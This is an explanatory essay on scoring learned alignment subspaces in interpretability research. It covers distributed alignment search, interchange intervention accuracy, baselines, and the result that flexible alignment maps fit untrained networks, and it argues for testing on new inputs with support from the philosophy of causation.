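# Out-of-distribution generalization of learned alignment subspaces as a test of genuine features

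## What is a learned alignment subspace, and how is it scored?

A learned alignment subspace is a set of directions in a neural network's internal state that researchers match, through training, to one variable of an algorithm they think the network may implement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study which algorithms trained networks carry out, use these subspaces to test claims such as "this language model adds the first two numbers before it uses the third". "Alignment" here means matching variables to parts of a network, not making AI systems act in accordance with human values.

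*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that anyone can account for a network's every output in terms of vectors and weights, but that such an account doesn't help a person understand the network. Researchers want a shorter description that is still true of the mechanism. Checking that the network answers correctly isn't enough to find one, because many different algorithms give the same answers. Researchers can tell some of these algorithms apart by intervening partway through the computation.

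### States, variables and swaps

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. The model's layers update these lists in turn, and the last layer's output is used to predict the next word. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, or state. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. A state with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The state's reading along a direction in that space is how far it extends in that direction, computed as the dot product of the state with a vector of length 1 pointing that way.

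The hypothesised algorithm is called the high-level model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses very small high-level models for the task of adding three numbers X, Y and Z. One computes an intermediate variable P = X + Y and then outputs P + Z. Another computes P = Y + Z and then outputs X + P. Both always give the correct sum, so their inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish them.

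An interchange intervention distinguishes the two algorithms by running each on one input, the base, while setting P to the value it has on another input, the source. If the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 9, the intervention sets P to 6 in the first algorithm, which then outputs 6 + 4 = 10. In the rival, it sets P to 10, and the output is 2 + 10 = 12. Neither output is the answer to the base (9) or the source (15).

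The researcher then makes the matching change to the network by running it on the base, replacing the part of the state that supposedly holds P with what that part contains on the source, and checking whether the answer is 10. If every such intervention has the same effect on the high-level model and on the network, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The theory leaves open which interventions to try. Pîslar and colleagues follow earlier work in swapping in values from real inputs, reasoning that the input and the high-level model together determine what such a value means.

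### The patch

We must also choose which part of the state to overwrite. Early methods overwrote groups of individual numbers, or neurons. But a concept is often spread over many neurons, which often take part in other concepts too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show the problem in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to give two hidden numbers, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

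The network gets all four cases right. Suppose the base is (false, true), with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source is (true, true), with hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Setting p to true in the high-level model changes its answer to "true". Copying only the first hidden number from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network still answers "false". Testing single neurons therefore misses the network's variable for p, which lies along the slanted direction (0.94, 0.34). Swapping along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network's answer changes to "true" as predicted.

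Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for such slanted directions in networks where nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Its intervention is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where h_base and h_source are the two states, and P (from here on a matrix, not the variable in the sum) is the orthogonal projection onto the alignment subspace. The formula takes the difference between the two states, keeps only the portion that lies in the subspace, and adds that to the base. *ReFT* (2024) writes the same operation as b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), where the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, so P = RᵀR.

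Suppose each state has two numbers and the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The base state is (1, 2) and the source state is (3, −1). Their components along the direction are 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0. The difference is −1.2, so the patch adds −1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.72, −0.96) to the base state, which gives (0.28, 1.04). The patched state's component along the direction is 0.168 + 0.832 = 1.0, the same as the source's. Its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still 0.4, the same as the base's, although the source's is −3.0.

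### How the search finds a subspace

DAS begins with a random rotation of the state and reserves a fixed number of the rotated coordinates for the variable. For each base and source pair, the high-level model supplies the answer y* that ought to follow the swap. The search then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to minimise a cross-entropy loss, which with a single right answer comes to

loss = − average over pairs of log p(y* | base run with h_new)

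The loss falls as the patched network gives y* more probability. The network's weights stay fixed, so training changes only the choice of directions. Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that judges whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For the two-variable algorithm they favoured, interventions on blocks of neurons found by search produced the predicted answer at most 60% of the time, while interventions on directions found by DAS did so 100% of the time.

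The number of directions remains a manual choice in DAS. For a state of 1,024 numbers, a thorough researcher would have to repeat the search for every size from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. After the rotation, a variable owns the coordinates between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂, and the boundaries are adjustable real numbers. Coordinate number k gets the weight

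σ((k − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − k)/β)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The patched coordinate is a blend: the weight times the source's value, plus one minus the weight times the base's value. Because the weight varies smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can move them.

The temperature β sets how sharp the edges are, and training lowers it step by step. With boundaries at 0 and 3 and β = 1, coordinate 2 has a weight of about 0.64, and coordinate 4, outside the boundary, still has 0.26. At β = 0.1 the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final scoring, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the blend back into the plain patch above. In some of their runs the boundary shrank to nothing, which they treat as a failure to find the variable at that location. In the successful runs a variable took up 5 to 10% of the state. Sizes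 vary a great deal, though. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of carrying in addition, the learned regions covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions and still failed to move the carry reliably.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the fraction of pairs on which the patched network gives the answer y*. A pair counts the same whether y* scores slightly or much higher than the other answers.

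How informative an IIA score is depends heavily on the pairs used to calculate it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose a pronoun for someone, such as a technician the text has called "they", after a sentence about a customer called "she". One candidate variable binds the technician to "they", and another holds the latest pronoun. On mixed pairs, both scored 1.00 at the same layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Trinley and colleagues warn that two mechanisms can tie merely because they often predict the same word. They then ran new searches on sets of pairs whose sources make the two variables predict different words. The binding variable scored 0.55 and 0.52 on these sets, and the latest-pronoun variable scored 0.70 and 0.55.

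Some hypotheses are also too easy to satisfy to be informative. In the three-number task, a variable that stands for the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer of GPT-2 Small, including early layers where the three numbers were still separate. Any subspace that carries the input's whole effect on the answer is enough to match that variable. Pîslar and colleagues call this high-level model trivial. Variables for the partial sums, which describe the order in which the numbers are added, got only middling scores in the layers where the addition takes place.

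### The floor

An IIA of 0.6 is hard to interpret unless you know what a useless subspace would score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from addition. The base is 17 + 25, where the ones digits produce a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, where they do not. Setting the carry to the source's value changes the expected answer from 42 to 32. But in randomly drawn pairs of sums, swapping the carry changes the expected answer only about half the time, and in the other half a patch that does nothing counts as a success.

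Researchers therefore estimate a floor, commonly in one of two ways. The first is to replace the learned rotation with a random one and score that. Wu and colleagues did this with Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on the task of determining whether a price lay between two bounds. At the best-known location, their favoured hypothesis scored 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. Two hypotheses included for contrast scored about 0.60 with a random rotation, so their learned peak of roughly 0.72 was only about 0.12 above the floor.

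The other baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent label. Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task. The search scored between 0 and 69%, depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent label would have scored 66%.

### The ceiling

The first upper reference point for a score is the network's own accuracy on the task. If the high-level model is always right and the network is right 85% of the time, as Alpaca was, the two should not be expected to agree on every intervention. Wu and colleagues colour their charts by where a score falls between the random-rotation floor and this ceiling. On that scale the favoured hypothesis scores (0.83 − 0.53) / (0.85 − 0.53), or about 0.94, while the contrasting ones, with a raw score of 0.72, come to about 0.6. The gap between them grows from 0.11 in raw scores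 to about 0.34. Mueller and colleagues instead drop every example the network gets wrong before they do any patching.

Task accuracy is a soft limit on an alignment's score. One of the price hypotheses scored 0.90 against a task accuracy of 0.85, which Wu and colleagues attribute to patches that leave the model in a better state than before.

The second reference is whole-state patching, which replaces the entire vector with the source's. It involves no training, so it cannot overfit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing every learned method against it, because it transfers only what the network computes at that place. It suits tasks where the expected answer after the swap is the source's own answer. In the three-number sum it would be the wrong ceiling, because it also replaces Z and so pushes the network towards 15, when the expected answer under the hypothesis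 is 10.

Mueller and colleagues found both situations when testing Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions. Whole-state patching and DAS each moved the answer token in 100% of cases at their best layer. For the answer's position in the list, which has to move while the answer letters stay in place, DAS reached 91% and whole-state patching 68%.

Even where whole-state patching is the right comparison, patching only a learned part of the state can score higher. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a one-dimensional direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a measure where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. A two-dimensional example illustrates their explanation. Suppose the source state differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output score rises by 1 for each unit of movement along either coordinate. Patching the whole state then adds 1 to the score. Patching only along the direction halfway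 between (1, 0) and (1, 1) adds 1.207, because it leaves out the perpendicular remainder, which would have lowered the score by 0.207. The partial patch also shifts the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the change of input did not affect.

To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole when patching the rest would move the output in the opposite direction. A search whose reward keeps increasing with the size of the effect will tend to find such parts. So a score above whole-state patching is not evidence that the variable is especially clean, and if anything is a reason to examine what the search did.

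### Held-out examples and new distributions

An IIA also depends on whether the pairs it is measured on were used in the search. The main results in Geiger and colleagues' original paper are accuracies on the training pairs. Later work more often holds out some pairs. For instance, Mueller and colleagues provide one set for training, another for tuning and two for testing.

These held-out pairs usually come from the same generator as the training pairs, with the same sentence template, range of numbers and two possible answers. Testing on them can show whether the search memorised particular pairs, but not whether it relied on something all the prompts share, because the held-out prompts share it too. For example, if every prompt asks for "yes" or "no", a direction that only switches the output from one word to the other can pass the test on thousands of new examples.

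A new distribution changes how prompts are generated. They may use another template, other values, another language or another task that ought to need the same variable. How far the new prompts fall outside the training distribution is a matter of degree. Mueller and colleagues' private test set for one task is only modestly outside, since it keeps the sentences' structure but uses names and objects that appear in none of the public data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports the IIA of DAS separately for validation data from inside and outside the training distribution.

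### Two readings of a high score

A subspace that scores far above its floor and close to its ceiling on held-out pairs can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that the network computes the hypothesised variable, stores it in that subspace and uses it later. Much of the literature assumes this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that practitioners treat a low training loss as sufficient evidence for the hypothesised algorithm. The second is that the result is a task-specific fit. The search may have found directions that happen to push the output the right way on prompts of this type, even though the network does not use them to represent the variable.

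The second reading is possible because the search has so much freedom. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable parameters, and maps that also bend the space have even more freedom. *ReFT* uses the same kind of subspace patch but also learns which values to write in, and this can teach language models new tasks without changing their weights. DAS is less powerful because its values must come from a real source run, but it is still optimised only to produce certain outputs.

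Some cases are mixed. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT, an older language model, that scored 100% as the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". They then searched inside that subspace and split it into the identities of the two words, with scores of up to 98%. The subspace did affect the answer, but it encoded the two words' identities rather than the entailment relation between them.

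The score on familiar prompts is the same under both readings, so choosing between them requires other evidence. One option is direct transfer, which means scoring the subspace on a different kind of prompt without further training. When Wu and colleagues did this with the subspaces from their untrained LLaMA model, the IIA fell to 0% on every changed version of the task.

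## Why is high accuracy on familiar inputs not enough?

An untrained network is a useful check on an alignment search because its weights are random and it contains no learned algorithm to find. A good score there reflects only what the search can do. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues reached 100% IIA on untrained language models. They also proved a theorem that largely explains this result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task.

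An alignment map converts a state into a new list of numbers of the same length. The researcher makes the swap in that list, then converts it back into a state. In DAS the map is a rotation, which only turns the space as a whole. The theorem also allows maps that bend the space, tear it or shuffle its points, as long as the conversion can be undone. It covers the interventions that IIA measures, whose replacement values come from real inputs.

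### The five assumptions

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any. This is true of text, since there are only finitely many strings of each length, and of digital images.
- Different inputs lead to different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers (the design behind most language models) with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
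- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that makes the rest of the network give it. Some language models have words that they can never rank first, whatever the state, but this seems to be rare.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
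- The network gives the right answer on every input.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

### Why the proof works

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. In the previous section's example, the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 9. After the swap, the algorithm that first computes P = X + Y should output 10, and the alternative that first computes P = Y + Z should output 12.

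Suppose the map gives every state its own serial number and writes that number into each coordinate, with the first coordinate reserved for P. If the base's state becomes (17, 17) and the source's becomes (42, 42), swapping P gives (42, 17). No input produces this list without a patch, so the map's inverse can send it to any unused state. The list also identifies the source (42) and the base (17), which together determine that the answer should be 10. The inverse therefore sends the list to a state at which the network answers 10. To support the rival algorithm, it would instead send the list to a state at which the network answers 12.

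There are always enough states for this. At least one state gives the answer 10, and all the states in a small region around it do too, because a network's output changes smoothly with its state. That region contains uncountably many states, but there are only countably many swapped lists, so each list can be assigned its own state and the map stays invertible. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry the earlier values forward.

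In this construction, the map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only turns the final state into an answer. The coordinate labelled P contains the identity of the whole source input, not a partial sum. Philosophers have similarly argued that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if nothing restricts the mapping.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the result "a form of extreme overfitting", because the map needs perfect information about the states and the network's responses to them. An entry for (42, 17) does not help with (43, 17). The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent could find it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an abstraction that holds on a fixed set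 of inputs guarantees little beyond that set, because one can always construct a model that matches the original on every input in the set but breaks the abstraction on a single input outside it.

### What a search can learn on a small network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practice. They used the task of comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger and colleagues had found a perfect alignment. Each object is a vector of four random numbers. The network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons each and gets more than 99% of cases right.

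The comparison covered three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and picks the best group. The second is linear, as in DAS. The third is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a small neural network that can be run backwards exactly. A RevNet layer splits the list of neuron values into halves, adds a learned function of the second half to the first, and then adds a learned function of the new first half to the second. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order restores the original list. Adding layers or widening the functions lets the map bend the space more. Each map was trained on 1.28 million interventions and scored on 10,000 others.

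With linear maps, the variables for the two equalities scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might take the difference between layers as evidence of where the network represents the variables. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on the same network before training, in the best of five runs, when guessing would give about 50%. As the network trained, the scores of simpler maps gradually rose to similar levels.

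Memorising can't explain the 80%, because the vectors are random real numbers and practically all the test inputs were new. The RevNet more likely learned to test for equality itself. A random network scrambles its input but keeps most of the information, so another network can learn to solve the task from the scrambled version. A flexible map can therefore succeed in two ways even when the network it is applied to doesn't compute the variable. It can store answers for the inputs it has seen, which must fail on new inputs, or it can compute the variable itself, which may still work on them.

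In another experiment, where the variable was the first vector itself, the RevNet did memorise answers. All three kinds of map scored about 50% on test data, although by the theorem, a perfect map exists. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, the RevNet scored over 99% on those interventions. When trained on 1.28 million, it never got above 55%, even on its training data. It had enough capacity to memorise a thousand cases but not to learn the far more complicated function that the proof describes.

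The network had kept the information. The researchers found no two inputs with the same state among 1.28 million, and they got the same result in ten repetitions. But the trained network had moved some states very close together. In the third layer, the closest pairs were about 0.0003 apart when both comparisons came out the same way, and 0.015 apart otherwise. A map would have to separate these states. In practice, the search therefore falls well short of the theorem's lookup table, by an amount that depends on the size of the map and the amount of data.

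### Untrained language models

The researchers then tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the language model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If the giver is the first, the high-level model outputs the second name, and vice versa. Changing the variable's value should therefore switch the answer to the other name.

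The search ran on models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, of which only the two larger ones learn the task. It patched half of the coordinates in the middle layer and trained for two epochs on a million interventions. With a RevNet as the map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. It also aligned, less accurately, with the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that the states of these small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

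The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a network that fails the task, but such a network can still score 100% on IIA. If base and source are the same input, the patch changes nothing, and no map can correct a wrong answer. But IIA scores only patched runs, and nearly all of them combine different inputs. The patched list is then usually one that no input produces, and the map can send it anywhere.

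In checkpoints of the 410M model, the result depends on the map. The model begins to solve the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. This seems to favour linear maps, and the researchers share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

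Low scores can also mislead. One of five versions of the 410M model, each trained from a different random starting point, learned the task but was hard to align even with a RevNet. The researchers attribute this to the training of the map, which they had not tuned extensively. On the untrained 31M model, the loss was flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of the search and then dropped suddenly, so anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that no alignment existed.

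### New names

The maps for Pythia were scored on sentences that the search had not seen, so by the usual standard they had passed a held-out test. But the names in those sentences also appeared in the training sentences. In a follow-up on the 410M model, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and evaluated them on a completely different set. On the untrained model, they could no longer find an alignment, even with a nonlinear map. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored fairly high.

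A likely reason is that an untrained model represents each name by an unrelated random vector, so what the map learns about Juana and Kristi doesn't carry over to other names. The trained model has to handle names it has rarely seen in this kind of sentence, so training would favor representing the order of the names in a way that doesn't depend on which names they are. The fairly high linear score is consistent with this, because a linear map is much less able to compute the order itself than a nonlinear one.

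The paper's discussion section states that the learned map "fails to generalise" when the names are disjoint, but does not mention that this happened only on the untrained model. The limitations section, by contrast, describes the maps as generalising to unseen test data. The results in the appendix are more encouraging for direct transfer than the discussion suggests. A trained network and a random one both scored perfectly on the ordinary test, but a single change of names distinguished them.

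The appendix reports this split only for the 410M model. The trained 31M and 70M models would have been a harder test. They have learned a good deal about English but can't do the task, so a subspace found in them can't be the variable they use to solve it. If such a subspace had still worked on new names, that would have shown that transfer can give a false positive in a trained network, while a failure would have made the case for using transfer as a test much stronger.

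### The random LLaMA control

Wu and colleagues had run a similar control two years earlier, with a rotation as the map. This was the search on an untrained LLaMA model that reached at most 69% on the price task, barely above a constant guess. The model's own accuracy was near 0% because it didn't answer "yes" or "no". Where the score was near chance, the subspace made the model produce one of these words, but not reliably the right one. The researchers also found a subspace that made it say "dog" and "give" instead.

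The rotation thus steered the output in a way that had no connection to prices. Its IIA was 0% on robustness checks that changed the price limits, the surrounding text or the answer words. A constant answer such as "yes" would have scored higher on most of these checks, so even the steering seems to have worked only on the original prompts.

This is weaker evidence than the Pythia result because 69% was already a poor score. It shows that transfer can expose a subspace that pushes the model towards the right kind of word, but comparing the score with the constant guess would have exposed it too. On Pythia, the score on familiar names was perfect, and the problem appeared only with new names.

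Wu and colleagues also applied the subspace to a second untrained LLaMA model with different random weights, and the score was again 0%. It is hard to learn much from this, because the coordinates of two networks that start from different random weights are unrelated, so even a genuine variable's subspace would probably fail in the second network.

### How much freedom should the map have?

A more flexible map can detect more ways of storing a variable, but its success is weaker evidence about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues measured this trade-off on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task uses three comparisons, a, b and c, each checking whether two vectors are equal. The network must compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is logically equivalent to "b and (a or c)". One algorithm stores the two variables "a and b" and "b and c", while the other stores the two variables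 "b" and "a or c".

The researchers trained a network to use the first algorithm by patching it during training and adjusting its weights until the patched answers matched that algorithm's. They then froze the network and searched it for both algorithms. From the second layer on, linear maps gave the first algorithm a perfect score and the second about 0.75. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 0.65. With a RevNet in place of the linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network, and both scored perfectly in the second.

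With linear maps, the hypotheses therefore ranked in the correct order. But the algorithm the network was not trained to use still scored 0.75, well above the score of about 0.5 that a patch that did nothing would have received here. A researcher who had tested only that algorithm might have taken the result as partial support for it.

Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's states. A powerful probe can learn the property on its own, while a weak one can miss a property that the network does represent. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a rule. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled rule for alignment maps either. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly.

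Researchers disagree about how often networks do so. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but reports no known nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A map restricted to linear functions may therefore miss little in practice. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can fit spurious features.

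### Wrong hypotheses about trained networks

In the Pythia and LLaMA controls, testing for transfer exposed alignments fitted to untrained networks. But researchers rarely need a test to show that a random network has no algorithm. They usually have a trained network that does the task and several hypotheses about how it does so. A wrong hypothesis is harder to expose in this case, because the search for an alignment can build on structure that the network really has.

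In the tests on networks with a known algorithm, the inputs were newly drawn random vectors, yet the wrong algorithm still scored nearly perfectly when the RevNet was used as the map. If a map can compute the wrong variable from information that remains in the network, it can do the same for new values. Exposing such a map would require a change that affects its calculation but not the network's, and drawing new vectors from the same range isn't such a change.

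The price task allows another informative test, which is to check whether rejected hypotheses also transfer to changed prompts. Wu and colleagues rejected two hypotheses, one based on the midpoint of the price range and one on the range as a whole, but both still scored about 0.1 above their floor on the trained Alpaca model. The robustness checks cover only the two favoured boundary hypotheses. If the rejected hypotheses had dropped to that floor on changed prompts while the favoured ones kept their scores, transfer would have distinguished right hypotheses from wrong ones within a single trained network. Without that comparison, the favoured hypotheses' success on new prompts is harder to interpret, since a wrong hypothesis might have kept its score as well.

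## What should a real variable do on new inputs, and how is that measured?

The case for scoring a subspace on new prompts has two premises and a conclusion.

1. When a network uses a variable, some mechanism computes it from the input and later layers read it, and the same mechanism serves many inputs. A subspace that holds the variable should therefore keep working when the prompts change.
2. When a subspace merely fits the training prompts, nothing inside the network makes it work on other prompts.
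3. So if a subspace keeps working on other prompts, it is more likely to hold a variable that the network uses.

Passing a test on new inputs is stronger evidence that a variable is genuine when task-specific fits rarely pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of genuine variables and 10% of task-specific fits pass. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of a genuine variable by 8. If 60% of the fits pass because the new prompts are too similar to the old ones, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

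*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses this argument to defend its results. It applies DAS to what linguists call mental spaces, the separate situations that a text can set up, such as a belief or a hypothetical. It counts transfer between types of space among the predictions that "a mere fit would not" make. This claim is the second premise, the weaker of the two, stated without qualification.

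### Mappings made after the fact

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* using a rock observed for seven minutes and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in the same total physical state twice, so its history can be divided into seven distinct stages. If we label stages 1, 3, 5 and 7 "A" and the others "B", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

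Chalmers objects that the labels describe only a single run. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to move from A to B under other conditions and behave correctly in states that never came up during those seven minutes. An alignment map fitted to a list of prompts is open to the same objection, and direct transfer is one way to test whether the map has this problem.

But Chalmers shows that the requirement rules out little. For automata with inputs and outputs, a system meets it if it gives the right outputs and has both a dial that stays wherever someone sets it and a memory that records every input. For example, a machine that always outputs 0, if it has a dial and a memory, also implements a machine that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The memory plays the same role as the serial numbers in the proof by Sutter, Minder and colleagues.

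These mappings cover every possible input, so no new prompts would expose them. The second premise is therefore a claim about searches rather than a truth about implementation. In practice, searches fall short of these ideal mappings, so a fitted map will tend to fail on some inputs.

Chalmers's remedy was to require states with several independent parts, each with its own place in the system. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem about alignment maps is a stronger triviality result than Putnam's, because it holds even under this kind of requirement.

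### Is generalising part of what a representation is?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality result. They say a network implements an algorithm if some permitted map turns the network into a system of which the algorithm is a causal abstraction. They are inclined to accept this as an analysis of implementation even with no limit on the maps, because the map guarantees control, meaning that every change one can make to the algorithm has a matching change to the network with the matching effect.

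They illustrate the drawback with two circuits that compare two pairs of objects. The first circuit checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. The second checks the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and copies it to the output. No part of the second circuit responds to the second pair alone, but its two inner values agree exactly when the objects in that pair are equal, so a suitable map turns the second circuit into the first. However, imitating a change to one of the first circuit's comparisons requires replacing the rules that compute the second circuit's inner values, not just setting new values.

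Many people would deny that the second circuit really runs the first algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this reaction to what people expect from a good explanation. Researchers see only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, including after further training. The task also usually has no sharp boundary. Suppose a child can do the comparison with shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A child who runs the general algorithm should also be able to do the comparison with arrows. If the child can't, the three authors conclude that the child's inner state represented sameness at best within a limited domain.

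On their account, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. Generalising is not one of these conditions, but they say that causal role alone isn't enough when an explanation has to predict behaviour on unseen inputs. They also report a stricter view, which they attribute to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that we are justified in calling something a representation only if it plays a pivotal part in how the system generalises. They find this view sensible when the aim is to predict unseen cases.

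The second condition, use, matters most for a learned subspace. A successful patch shows that changing these coordinates can change the answer, but not that the network relies on them without the patch.

### Invariance comes in degrees

James Woodward connects causation and stability more tightly. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he defines an intervention as a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but fixing the needle at a low reading doesn't bring one on, so the barometer is not a cause. In Woodward's view, the outcome's response to an intervention is what causation is, not just evidence of it.

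But Woodward only requires the relationship to hold under some interventions, and how far it extends is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring whose force is proportional to how far it is stretched. The spring breaks if stretched too far, but the law is still causal within its range. By this standard, a variable that works only for questions about prices in dollars could still be real.

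Woodward distinguishes changes to the quantities that a generalisation is about from changes to the background. Any generalisation, even an accidental one, still holds under some background changes. If every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 was a dime, this would still have been true had Mars been elsewhere in its orbit. But adding a penny would have made it false, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime.

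For a subspace, the generalisation is that replacing its value with the value from a source input changes the model's answer as the algorithm predicts. Sources with new values vary the cause, while a new template varies the background. If a researcher changes a detail that no rival explanation depends on, a spurious subspace will still produce the predicted answers, because the change doesn't affect whatever made it work before. The second premise therefore holds only for changes that bear on a particular rival explanation.

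Woodward's definition also shows why a perfect IIA can mislead. If the learned subspace contains a direction that affects the answer through something other than the hypothesised variable, patching the subspace is not a clean intervention on that variable. Treating it as one assumes that the subspace contains the variable and nothing else that affects the answer, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

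Researchers still have to decide which changes matter. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe imagines a society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, so that a gene for dark skin affects whether a woman can read. Woodward replies that the gene meets his minimal condition for a cause, but that the link would vanish in a society without the prejudice. He says that values and interests influence which changes people consider, but that whether the link survives a given change is objective. In interpretability, the equivalent is to state the claim before testing it, because "the model compares prices this way in English" and "the model compares quantities this way" call for different tests.

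### Does one mechanism serve many inputs?

The first premise is an empirical claim about how trained networks work. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that algorithmic structure appears in a network's hidden layers as the network begins to generalise, when a general method replaces memorised answers. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would get variants of a task right, such as the price question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. This evidence supports the premise for inputs on which the network succeeds.

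However, a network that succeeds on two kinds of input might have learned a separate mechanism for each, or might store the same variable along different directions for the two kinds. A failed transfer is therefore weaker evidence against a variable than the premise implies when read as a strict rule.

### Choosing the change

The table lists six changes, roughly in order of how much of the network's processing they alter. The examples come from the price task and the sentence about who gave whom a mango, with a few additions.

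| Change | Example | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New values | Prices that never occurred in the search | The map stored answers for particular prices |
| New entities | Other people's names | The map learned the vectors of particular names |
| New template | The same question in other words, or after unrelated text | The subspace tracks a phrase or position that all training prompts share |
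| New output words | "True" and "false" in place of "yes" and "no" | The subspace switches between two answer words |
| New task | Whether a date falls between two others | The subspace steers one task's answer and holds nothing that other tasks use |
| New language or modality | The question in French, or as a picture | The subspace depends on particular word pieces |

Testing on new names was enough to show that the fit to the untrained Pythia model did not reflect a real variable, but testing on new values would not have shown that the flexible maps had learned to compare random vectors themselves.

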